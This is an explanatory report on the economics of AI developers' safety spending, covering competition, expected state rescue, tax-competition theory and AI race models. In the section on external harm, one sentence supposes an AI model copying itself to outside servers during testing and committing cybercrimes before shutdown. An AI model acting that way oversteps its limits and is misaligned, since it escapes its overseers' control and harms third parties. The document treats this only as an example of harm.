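# Competition and expected state rescue as influences on AI developers' safety spending

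## Safety spending and the two explanations for its level

Safety spending is the money, computing power, staff and time that a developer of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, uses to make harm from its systems less likely or less severe. It includes any delay the developer accepts for that purpose. Developers largely set the amount themselves. One explanation for low spending is competition, since a developer that spends more on safety than its rivals may release its systems later and earn less. Another is that the developer expects the state to help after a disaster and so has less to fear from one. Economists have studied both kinds of behaviour in local governments. Some towns cut taxes to attract residents and businesses, and some overspend because they expect a higher level of government to pay their debts.

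### What counts as safety spending

Much of the work takes place around the release of a new model. Before release, developers test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with building weapons, and have people attack it to find weaknesses, which is called red-teaming. They also train it to refuse harmful requests, and after release they monitor how people use it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these practices and counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a document on how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Safety spending also covers security to protect models from hackers and disloyal employees, and alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend.

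Safety research requires money, and its experiments use chips that could otherwise train a stronger model or answer customers' questions. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that gives 50 percent of its computing power to capabilities research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research. These shares are assumptions, but any developer that gives safety a larger share must take it from customers or capabilities research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a similar trade-off in the draft prospectus for its public share sale. The company called safety work "resource-intensive" and said that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive specialists and safety, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

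Delay is the least visible item because no invoice records it. A developer that holds back a finished model for two months of testing gives up two months of sales, and Bengio and colleagues add that it may lose market share to less cautious competitors. Without such delay, testing may not keep up. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that new models could develop too quickly to leave enough time for evaluation and safeguards, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. However, waiting does not always reduce harm. In Gan's model, slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to whatever dangerous model is already in use. Delay counts as safety spending only when the developer accepts it to reduce harm, so a wait for chips or electricity does not count.

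A good deal of safety spending also improves the product. A travel agency that uses a chatbot to deal with customers does not want it to give unqualified legal advice about cancelled bookings, and will pay for a model that avoids this. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses this example to introduce an economic model of the AI supply chain in which both the agencies and the supplier of the underlying AI model invest in safety because it raises their profits. The analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. Legitimate safety research can also advance capabilities, so a developer's accounts may not clearly separate safety spending from product spending.

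Customers have much less reason to pay for the protection of strangers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents that hurt a firm's customers from accidents that hurt third parties. One of its third-party examples is an AI model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims bought nothing from the developer, so they cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere. External harm, which falls on people other than the developer and its owners, affects the developer's decisions only so far as courts, regulators, public anger or its own conscience lead the developer to take it into account.

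### Where the two explanations come from

Local governments can enter a race to the bottom when they compete for residents and capital. One town lowers its business tax to attract a factory and the neighbouring towns follow. The factories end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but every town has less money for schools and roads. Models of tax competition show when this happens and when it does not. In the AI version, developers compete by cutting safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar outcome, in which all companies invest less in safety than they would prefer and their relative positions in the race stay much the same. In its Charter, a public statement of principles, OpenAI also expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

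Other towns get into trouble because they expect the province to cover their deficits, which leaves them little reason to avoid one. Economists call this a soft budget constraint, a term the Hungarian economist János Kornai coined for state-owned firms in socialist economies, which could count on the state to cover their losses. Other researchers later applied it to local governments. *Optimal Transfer Mechanism for Municipal Soft-Budget Constraints in Newfoundland* (2025) summarises the mechanism that later theorists formalised: once the deficit exists, a bailout may well be the efficient choice, and because the town can foresee this, it makes less effort to avoid the deficit. This is a case of moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. Ordinary insurance can have the same effect.

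Expected rescue is an AI developer's belief that the state will cover part of its losses if it fails or causes serious harm. This belief can change the developer's behaviour before any government has paid or promised anything, and a government may find it hard to dispel. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that no government can credibly rule out in advance that it will bail out a critical sector or relieve the victims of a disaster. Trout counts emergency services and relief for victims as forms of rescue, since they can cover costs that the firm would otherwise have to pay. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), companies with this kind of protection may take excessive risks or cut corners on safety, but the empirical evidence is mixed.

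The two explanations differ in what the developer wants. Developers in a race would each prefer to spend more if the others did too, so a rule that bound all of them would leave them better off. A developer that expects the state to rescue it is content with its low spending, though taxpayers and potential victims would like it to spend more.

### An illustrative model

A small model puts both pressures into a single calculation. It is an illustration, and all of its numbers are invented. A developer chooses its safety spending s, in billions of dollars, to make this sum as small as possible:

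c·s + p·e^(−ks)·L·(1−r)

The term c·s is the cost of the spending, where c is the full cost of each safety dollar. Without rivals c equals 1, and with rivals it is higher because the dollar also slows the developer down and reduces its profit. The rest of the formula is the loss that the owners expect to bear. In it, p is the chance of a disaster if the developer spends nothing, k is how fast spending lowers that chance, L is what the owners stand to lose, and r is the share of that loss they expect the state to cover.

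An additional dollar of spending costs c and reduces the owners' expected loss by k·p·e^(−ks)·L·(1−r). The developer goes on spending until the two are equal, which gives

s = (1/k)·ln(k·p·L·(1−r)/c)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the developer spends nothing at all.

Suppose that p is 10 percent, L is $200bn and k is 0.5, so that every $1.4bn of spending halves the risk. With no rivals and no prospect of rescue, the developer spends $4.6bn and cuts the chance of disaster to 1 percent. It stops there because a further dollar would save its owners less than a dollar. The table shows the effect of changing these conditions. Its last column assumes that a disaster would cost society, including the owners, $1,000bn.

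| Case | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Expected loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals, no rescue (c = 1, r = 0) | $4.6bn | 1% | $10bn |
| Owners expect the state to cover half (r = 0.5) | $3.2bn | 2% | $20bn |
| Rivals double the cost of a safety dollar (c = 2) | $3.2bn | 2% | $20bn |
| Both pressures (c = 2, r = 0.5) | $1.8bn | 4% | $40bn |
| Owners bear the full social loss (L = $1,000bn) | $7.8bn | 0.2% | $2bn |

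The cost c can also fall below 1, since some safety work improves the product. If each safety dollar brings in 50 cents of extra profit, c is 0.5, and the developer spends $6.0bn. Competition for customers who care about safety could therefore raise spending.

The model has a conventional form. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, also lets risk fall exponentially with spending, but adds a share of the risk that no spending can remove. The amounts also fall within a standard limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's 2002 proof for information security that, under broad assumptions, the best level of protective spending never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. The owners' expected loss with no spending is $20bn, and $4.6bn is 23 percent of it. The model's weak point is k,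 the most important number in the formula. A real developer has to guess it because, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, evidence on how well safety practices work outside the laboratory remains limited.

### Why the level of spending does not reveal its cause

Rivalry alone and expected rescue alone each cut spending from $4.6bn to $3.2bn. In the model, c and r affect spending only through the ratio (1−r)/c, so doubling the cost of a safety dollar has the same effect as halving the loss that the owners bear. An outsider who sees the developer spend $3.2bn cannot tell whether rivalry or expected rescue reduced its spending.

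A developer would also spend $3.2bn if it put the initial chance of disaster at 5 percent when it is really 10 percent. Trout considers such optimism likely in a young industry with many venture-funded startups, where the firm most willing to rush is probably also the one that most underestimates the danger. A developer that assumes half of the risk is beyond anyone's control, as in Jones's baseline, would spend the same amount. To separate the possible causes, a researcher needs to see spending change when only one of them changes, for instance when a government rules out a bailout while competition stays the same.

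Even when both pressures are known to be at work, it is hard to determine how much of the risk each one causes. With both, the remaining risk is 4 percent. Removing rivalry first lowers it to 2 percent, and then removing expected rescue lowers it to 1 percent. In the opposite order, removing expected rescue produces the larger drop. The same difficulty arises in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which uses a much larger model of three competing developers. The two forces there are the contest for commercial leadership and the fact that each developer bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In the scenario where development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between a race and a common rule. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of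 the gap.

Developers can also spend too little on safety when they have no rivals and no prospect of rescue. Economists usually define the efficient level of care as the point at which a further precaution costs as much as it is worth to everyone affected. In the example, that level is $7.8bn, but owners facing neither pressure choose $4.6bn because they weigh only the $200bn that falls on them and ignore the $800bn that falls on others. This $3.2bn gap is larger than the $2.8bn reduction that rivalry and expected rescue cause together. Other numbers could reverse that ranking, but proof that developers spend too little would still not be enough to prove that a race or moral hazard is the cause.

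Jones's estimates compare the benefit to society of a lower risk of human extinction with the cost of reducing that risk. In most of the scenarios, they justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. The exceptions are mainly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Jones called the right amount "way bigger than anything we're spending now". If that is correct, the shortfall is large, but the estimates don't show how much of it comes from competition, from expected rescue or simply from harm to others that developers don't bear.

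Caution also costs society less than it costs the developer. When a careful developer loses sales to a faster rival, the rival gains most of what the developer loses, so the doubling of c in the table is largely a private cost. Part of it still falls on society, because customers lose something when better models reach them later. Gan includes this loss in the comparison of ways to pay for safety research, and it means the socially best amount could be somewhat below $7.8bn.

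### What the model leaves out

The model treats c, the cost of caution, as fixed, but it depends on what rivals do, and rivals react. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on people who chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. They responded to the opponent's previous choice, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The finding suggests that c is higher for a trailing developer than for the leader, although players in an experiment are very different from company boards. In Gan's simulations, when one developer slows to the pace that a common rule would set, the others slow only part of the way. A catastrophe at any one developer also destroys what all the others hope to gain, so a careful developer faces a risk that its own spending cannot reduce.

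The model also omits developers' own concern for safety, which would lead them to give some weight to external harm. A developer that counted a tenth of the $800bn borne by others would spend $5.3bn instead of $4.6bn. Anthropic's prospectus commits the company to developing AI for the benefit of humanity. It calls this its "Company Purpose", a term that Wang and Soni counted 42 times in 318 pages in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). A statement of purpose is weak evidence of how much weight a developer gives to external harm, particularly in a document written to sell shares, and Wang and Soni found no figure in the filing for what Anthropic spends on safety research. The company also wrote that it expects the market to reward reliable and secure systems, but that is a commercial reason for safety spending and would be included in c.

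Finally, there are disasters that no state could repair. Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". After human extinction, or a permanent loss of control over AI, there would be no treasury left to pay, so owners who took such an outcome seriously would have to set r at zero for it. Expected rescue can therefore lower spending only against disasters that are large enough for a government to step in but small enough that it still can. Competition can lower spending against disasters of any size, because a developer loses the same customers from a month's delay whether the precaution guards against a data leak or the end of human control.

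## Competition between governments and what carries over to AI developers

The theory of local taxation explains how rivals can all end up with less protection than they would jointly choose. In 1972 the economist Wallace Oates suggested that officials who want to attract business keep taxes low and therefore spend too little on local services, particularly those that don't benefit business. Economists turned this idea into formal models in the mid-1980s. John Douglas Wilson's survey *Theories of Tax Competition* takes its basic model from *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods* by Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986).

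### How tax competition lowers public services

The model has many identical towns, where firms produce goods with land and capital, such as machines. The country's total stock of capital is fixed, but its owners can move it freely between towns, so it earns the same return after tax everywhere. Each town taxes the capital within its borders and spends the revenue on services for residents, such as schools. It can also charge every resident a fixed sum, called a head tax, up to a limit. The local government tries to make its residents as well off as possible.

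When a town raises its tax on capital, firms there use less of it and the rest moves to neighbouring towns. Let T be the tax per unit of capital, K the capital in the town, and φ the amount of capital that leaves for each unit of tax increase. A small increase dT costs residents K·dT, because the owners of capital can earn the same return elsewhere and the burden therefore falls on the income from the town's land. The town's revenue rises by only (K − Tφ)·dT, since it no longer collects tax on the capital that left. The ratio of these two amounts is what one more dollar of services costs the residents. At the best tax rate, they value the last dollar of services at exactly that cost:

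U_P/U_C = 1/(1 − Tφ/K)

The left side is the amount of private consumption that residents would give up for another dollar of services. The right side depends on Tφ/K, the share of the additional revenue that the town loses when capital moves away. If no capital moved away, φ would be zero and the town would expand its services until the last dollar was worth one dollar to residents. With an outflow, the right side is greater than 1, so the town stops expanding services while another dollar of them is still worth more than one dollar to residents.

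In an invented example, a town has $1bn of capital and taxes it at 2 percent a year, and each increase of 0.1 percentage points drives away $10m. The increase costs residents about $1m but raises only about $0.8m, so a dollar of services costs them $1.25. The town will therefore turn down a school that is worth $1.20 for every dollar spent on it. However, the $10m goes to other towns, which also tax it at 2 percent and collect $0.2m. When their gain is included, a dollar of services costs only a dollar, and the school is worth building. Wilson explains that the inefficiency arises because a higher tax in one region benefits the others, but the region's government ignores that benefit because it cares only about its own residents.

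The towns are identical and choose the same tax, so capital does not move, and its owners bear the tax through a lower return. Services are still too low everywhere because each government expected capital to leave if it alone raised its tax. If the towns could use the head tax without limit, they would stop taxing capital and provide the efficient amount of services. Zodrow and Mieszkowski prove that every tightening of the limit on the head tax lowers services to residents, whatever the tax on capital was before.

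In this model, each town's government takes its neighbours' taxes as given and sets its own too low, without undercutting any other town. A race to the bottom therefore does not require a series of visible cuts.

The result is less general when the services go to firms, as with a road to an industrial estate. Towns that can tax only capital still provide too little. For towns that use both taxes, a tighter limit on the head tax could in theory increase these services, if the services made capital much less likely to leave. Zodrow and Mieszkowski call this case a "curiosum". They also assume that a tax increase drives capital away even when the town spends the revenue on something firms can use. In a footnote, they describe the opposite result: towns would tend to provide too much if they competed for residents and each new resident lowered the cost of services per head.

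### When competition leads to efficient services

Thirty years earlier, Tiebout (1956) had argued in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* that when communities compete, people reveal which public services they want by choosing where to live. Central government cannot learn this in the same way, and people have a reason to understate how much they want a service, because they hope to enjoy it while others pay. Under local competition, a family with children moves to a suburb that spends heavily on schools, while someone else prefers a town with a municipal golf course, and each pays the local taxes. The local government does not have to find out what people want, because they move to places whose taxes and services suit them.

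The argument depends on strong assumptions. People must be able to move freely, know what each community offers and have many communities to choose from. Their jobs must not tie them to a place, so Tiebout supposes they live on dividends. Each community must have a size at which its services cost least per resident, for instance because its beach has room for only 13,000 people, and communities below that size must try to attract newcomers. Finally, one community's services must not affect people in other communities. Tiebout recognised that this condition often fails. A town that sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease protects the trees next door, and poor policing in one town harms its neighbours. Where such effects are large, he thought some services might have to be organised above the local level.

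The two theories conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the effect of competition depends on whether the people or firms that can leave pay more in tax than it costs to serve them. In later versions of Tiebout's theory, as Wilson describes them, each resident pays a tax equal to the cost of serving that resident, so a town loses nothing when someone leaves. In Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, capital is taxed but requires no services, so every departure reduces revenue without reducing costs. Wilson notes that the distortion would disappear if the tax on capital only covered the cost of the services that capital uses.

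Other economists doubt that real towns come close to Tiebout's conditions. In *The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout*, Stiglitz (1982) called the assumptions behind efficient competition "fairly restrictive". In *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization*, Calabrese, Epple and Romano (2011) modeled many communities and different kinds of households, using realistic parameters. They found large inefficiencies when the communities relied on property taxes, and showed that head taxes could remove them.

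Environmental protection is closer to AI safety than schools are, and competition can produce the right amount of it too. *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) models local officials who choose a tax or subsidy on capital and a standard for local environmental quality. They want to attract capital because it raises wages. If the workers in each jurisdiction are alike and decide by majority vote, they set the tax on capital at zero and tighten the environmental standard until a further improvement would cost society as much as they would be willing to pay for it. Voters who would earn more under a weaker standard would also breathe dirtier air, so they weigh both effects.

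The result fails when the jurisdiction has groups with different interests. Retired residents, for example, may care about the air but gain nothing from higher wages. It also fails when the jurisdiction taxes capital. Each new factory then brings revenue as well as higher wages, which gives officials a reason to accept more pollution than the wages alone would justify. Zodrow and Mieszkowski's condition reflects the same effect, since the outflow of capital matters there only if T is greater than zero.

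### Tests on US states

Most of the tests described here concern the enforcement of environmental law in the United States. The federal government sets national standards for air, water and hazardous waste, but the states do most of the inspecting and punishing and have wide discretion over how strict to be. A state that wants to attract industry can therefore be lenient without changing any law. The theory of a race to the bottom predicts that a state will relax its enforcement when its competitors are more lenient but will not tighten it when they are stricter.

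In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, Konisky (2007) looked for this pattern in states' annual enforcement of federal air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000. States clearly reacted to the states they competed with for investment, but not in the asymmetric way the theory predicts, because they also followed competitors that became stricter, even though this could drive investment away. His doctoral thesis, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement*, similarly found that competition led some states to weaken enforcement and others to strengthen it.

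One possible reason for the mixed result is that only vulnerable states race. Konisky (2007) tested this with the same data in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*. He measured inspections and enforcement actions per regulated facility and related each state's figure to a population-weighted average for the other states in its region. The analysis controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes. Because neighbouring states influence each other at the same time, he used characteristics such as the competitors' income and population to isolate the competitors' effect. The samples ranged from 593 to 752 state-year observations.

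The results gave the theory little support. In three of the six comparisons by size of economy, only states with smaller economies responded to their competitors. When the competitors changed their enforcement by 10 percent, these states changed theirs by 7 to 14 percent in the same direction. In the other three comparisons, only states with larger economies responded. The results for mobile industry were further from the prediction, because states whose factories could move most easily should have been under the greatest pressure but did not respond in any comparison. States with less mobile industry responded in five of six.

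Other studies disagree about whether states respond to more lenient or stricter competitors. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found the predicted asymmetry in surface mining regulation. States adjusted their enforcement when it was stricter than their competitors' but did not respond significantly when it was more lenient. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), as summarised by Konisky, found the reverse in the costs that manufacturers paid to reduce pollution. States followed competitors that began with stricter policies and ignored those with weaker ones, which is closer to a race to the top.

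The most recent evidence supports the race to the bottom. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined surface mining and air pollution enforcement over 35 years and found the asymmetric pattern in both, although Konisky had not found it for air pollution in the shorter period. In surface mining, the effect was stronger under Republican presidents. Competition also seems to influence legislation. Many states have passed laws that forbid their agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires, and Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom*, found that economic competition between states helped these laws to spread.

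Taxes themselves provide a counterexample. Chirinko and Wilson (2017), in *Tax Competition among U.S. States*, studied taxes on capital in the 48 contiguous states from 1965 to 2006. Rates had fallen sharply, and many commentators blamed a race to the bottom. Chirinko and Wilson compared this explanation with what they call a seesaw, in which a state responds to lower taxes elsewhere by raising its own. In an earlier talk to tax officials, *Tax Competition Among U.S. States for Mobile Business Capital*, Wilson (2011) said that the conventional belief in a race to the bottom was wrong. Falling rates alone are therefore weak evidence of a race, since states can lower their taxes for reasons unrelated to their neighbours.

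All of these tests measure how states react to each other, but the theory is about how much enforcement they end up with. In Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, every town provides too little even though none reacts to a neighbour's cut. A study could therefore find no downward race even if enforcement was too weak in every state. It could also mistake a correction for a harmful race, because a state that relaxes enforcement after its neighbours do may have had rules that were too strict. To measure the damage, a researcher would need to know how much enforcement the states would have chosen together, which their reactions alone do not show.

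### From governments to AI developers

These models apply to AI developers only by analogy. Zodrow and Mieszkowski, Tiebout, and Oates and Schwab all wrote about governments, and the tests concern US states. The analogy also reverses the role of firms, which in the original models are among those who can leave a government. Here the developer takes the government's place, and others may leave it.

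| Local government | AI developer |
|---|---|
| Government | Developer |
| Mobile capital | Investors and customers |
| Residents | Staff |
| Public services | Safety |
| Tax on capital | Higher prices, later releases or lower returns that pay for safety |
| Tax revenue lost when capital leaves | Profit lost when customers or investors leave |
| Head tax | Funds for safety that nobody can avoid by switching developer, such as a public grant |

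The gain to neighbours that a government ignores carries over best to AI developers. A careful developer likewise ignores the profit that rivals make when its customers leave for them. The factor 1/(1 − Tφ/K) then plays the same role as c, the full cost of a safety dollar in the previous section's illustrative model. The factor was 1.25 in the town example. For it to reach 2, the value that represented rivalry in that model, the developer would have to lose half of each additional dollar it tried to raise for safety.

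Developers are also more like towns that tax capital than towns that don't. They spend heavily on training a model before they sell any access to it, and can recover that money only if customers pay more than it costs to serve them. Each customer who leaves therefore reduces the developer's profit, just as a town that taxes capital loses revenue when capital leaves. Zodrow and Mieszkowski expect such towns to provide too few public services, and Oates and Schwab's finding that competition is efficient no longer holds for them.

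The pressure could reverse if customers valued a safety measure at more than it cost them. They would then move to the careful developer, much as Tiebout's families move towards good schools. Zodrow and Mieszkowski rule this out by assuming that a tax increase always drives capital away. That assumption is reasonable for a general tax on factories, but it may be wrong for a measure that makes an AI model more reliable. Only evidence about customers and staff can show whether they reward safety in this way.

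The analogy is weakest on who benefits. Residents use their town's schools and, in Oates and Schwab's model, breathe its air, but much of the harm from AI would fall on people who are neither customers nor staff of the developer. Tiebout's condition that one community's services must not affect another's therefore fails for the most serious risks. Staff are also a poor substitute for residents because they do not usually elect the company's management, as residents do their government.

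A town counts the full benefit of its services and misjudges only their cost, so it would provide the efficient amount if capital could not leave. A developer also leaves out most of the benefit of its safety spending, so an agreement between developers could remove the effect of rivalry and still leave that spending too low, as in the illustrative model.

Governments also disappear much less often than firms. A town that taxes too heavily loses some factories but keeps its land and most of its people, and it can lower the tax later. A developer that falls behind may fail to raise the money for its next model and have to close or sell itself to a rival. Zodrow and Mieszkowski's condition describes small adjustments, in which slightly more tax drives away slightly more capital, but if a developer is close to failure, one more month of testing could put it out of business. If careful developers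 fail more often than careless ones, average caution in the industry falls even when no surviving firm changes its behaviour.

A prize for being first can also give AI developers a reason to hurry that governments competing on tax do not have.

The models also assume that the total amount of capital is fixed, so any capital one town loses goes to another. In AI, by contrast, the total can shrink, because investors can put their money into other industries and customers can do without AI. If every developer raised its prices to pay for safety, some customers would stop buying AI, and no rival would gain their business. That part of the cost falls on society too, and it weakens the case for a joint increase in safety spending to the same extent. A serious accident could also shrink the market for every developer, which gives developers a shared interest in safety that towns competing for a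 fixed stock of capital don't have.

Finally, Tiebout assumes many small communities, as do Zodrow and Mieszkowski. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so customers and staff have a limited choice of safety policies and may not find one that suits them. Each developer is also large enough to affect its rivals directly, through the price of chips or the salaries of researchers. Wilson discusses large regions that affect each other's prices in a similar way. He concludes that these effects make policies differ inefficiently between regions, but are not by themselves evidence that public spending is too low overall.

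## The race to be first and how speed displaces safety

An AI developer may gain a great deal by building a very capable system a month before its rivals, if being first wins it customers and investment that they cannot win back. Economists model this kind of rivalry as a contest, in which participants compete for a prize that only one of them can have. Safety suffers because it uses time or resources that could help the developer win, and because much of the danger from skipping it falls on others.

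### The first model of an AI race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the basic model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does. The number e, called enmity in the paper, measures how much worse a rival's safe win is for a team than its own. At e = 0 the two are equally good for the team, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

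If no team knows any capability, including its own, all of them choose the same level of safety:

s = μ/(n·e), up to a maximum of 1

where n is the number of teams. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s·e. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The formula gives the level at which the gain and the cost are equal.

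In this model, μ sets how much skill matters to winning, and e falls as the teams' shared stake grows. When both are 1, two teams run a 50 percent risk of disaster and four teams run a 75 percent risk. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and four run a 50 percent risk. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because differences in skill then decide the outcome more often than cutting corners does.

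A race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's positions. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it chose more safety than that, the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. Two teams that know they are almost level therefore take almost no precautions. In the example with two teams and e = 1, the average risk rises from 50 to 67 percent. However, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reviews later models in which publishing capabilities lowers the risk, except in very rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

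Adding a team can lower the risk, but only if the teams hardly mind losing. If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses a safety level s = c/(ne − e + 1), so more capable teams are more careful. With e = 0.1 and μ = 1, a third team lowers the average risk from 39 to 38 percent, because the best of three teams is usually more capable than the best of two.

### More developers and larger budgets

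In Armstrong's model, teams give up speed for safety but have no budget to divide. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm, whichever one causes it. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

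The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain when AGI arrives. If there are more firms than that, each expects to lose but races anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that such a firm may as well try to win, because a catastrophe would hurt it whether or not it took part.

In an invented example, ten firms compete to build a system for a prize of $900bn, with a 50 percent chance of doom. Doom would cost each firm's owners $200bn of other wealth, even if their firm had stayed out. If all ten are equally likely to win, each expects to gain $45bn from the prize and lose $100bn from doom. If one firm withdrew while the other nine continued and the danger stayed about the same, it would still expect to lose the $100bn but would give up the $45bn. So all ten firms race, although all would be better off if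 nobody built the system.

Larger budgets for every firm always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they reduce the danger when there are fewer firms than the critical number and increase it when there are more. A plausible explanation is that larger budgets change what a firm can expect from the rest of the race. When there are few firms, AGI is worth having, so bringing it closer improves every firm's prospects. Each firm then has less reason to gamble on winning at once and shifts resources towards safety. When there are many firms, each expects to lose from AGI, so bringing it closer worsens their prospects and leaves them with less to lose by rushing. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

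However, support can backfire, depending on who receives it. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and a disaster harms all of them. The model allows for more capable systems being harder to make safe. Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. If a 1 percent rise in performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by 1.5 percent, doubling the computing power spent on each lowers those odds by about 16 percent, so cheaper computing power makes the race more dangerous. If the effect of performance is only 0.5 percent, the same doubling raises the odds by 19 percent.

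A large subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the other developers can hardly compete and the favoured one is free to be careful. But a small subsidy can increase the danger. Subsidising a developer that considers safety much harder to achieve than its rivals do usually helps, whereas subsidising one that is only somewhat more cautious often does harm. Jensen and colleagues found these results by computing equilibria for particular parameter values, assuming that no developer can leave the race.

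### How much of the speed comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan tries to measure the effect of the prize. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose a fixed share of their computing power for capability research, while the share for safety stays at 5 percent. When they race, they use 50 percent for research and finish in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, the period would last 69 months.

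The rule would almost stop capability research, cutting it to 0.06 percent of computing power. Progress would continue because total computing power doubles every six months. The probability of a catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent. A milder rule, which delays the end of the period by at most 12 months, would set capability research at 7.7 percent of computing power and lower the probability of a catastrophe to 47 percent.

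To separate the causes, Gan asks how much safer one more month must make the industry before a developer accepts the delay. The measure is the cumulative hazard, which adds up the danger of each month over the whole period. A catastrophe probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Under a common rule, the developers accept another month if it lowers the hazard by at least r, the rate at which they discount later profits. A developer in the race requires a reduction of

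N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where N is the number of developers. The first term is N times r because each developer counts only the danger to its own profits, which is 1/N of the danger its speed adds for the industry. The second term is the contest. In it, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much a head start improves the chance of winning. With three developers, r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent. A racing developer therefore turns down a month of delay unless it lowers the hazard by about 0.083, while the common rule would accept one that lowered it by 0.0025.

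The contest adds far more to the risk than developers' failure to count all the danger their own research adds, but, as with the two pressures in the illustrative model, the size of its contribution depends on which cause is removed first. Removing only the contest lowers the required reduction to 0.75 percent and the probability of catastrophe to 12 percent. If the contest remains but each developer counts all the danger its own research adds, the figures fall to 2.75 percent and 33 percent. The two causes reinforce each other because a developer that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every benefit of speed, including the prize. Gan therefore averages each cause's contribution over the two orders of removal.

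| | Higher assumed risk | Lower assumed risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability in the race | 75% | 25% |
| Catastrophe probability under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of this difference due to the contest, if one removes it before the other cause | 91% | 69% |
| Part due to the contest, if one removes it after the other cause | 39% | 20% |
| Mean of these two figures | 65% | 44% |

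The averages of 65 and 44 percent differ because of how Gan sets κ. He assumes that racing developers use half their computing power for research, then chooses the κ that makes this their best choice, rather than measuring κ in the market. When the assumed risk is 75 percent, one more month of delay at that pace would lower the hazard by 8.3 percent, so only a very strong contest can explain why developers refuse it. At 25 percent risk, a month of delay would lower the hazard by 1.7 percent. Discounting and the danger to others account for 0.75 of that 1.7 percent, which leaves much less for the contest to explain.

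No value of κ produces the assumed pace if the assumed risk is below about 11.8 percent. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for catastrophe, but he argues that the risk at full speed should be higher than these general estimates. The decomposition therefore shows how strong the contest must be if full-speed development is very dangerous and developers still choose it, but it is weaker evidence that the contest is that strong.

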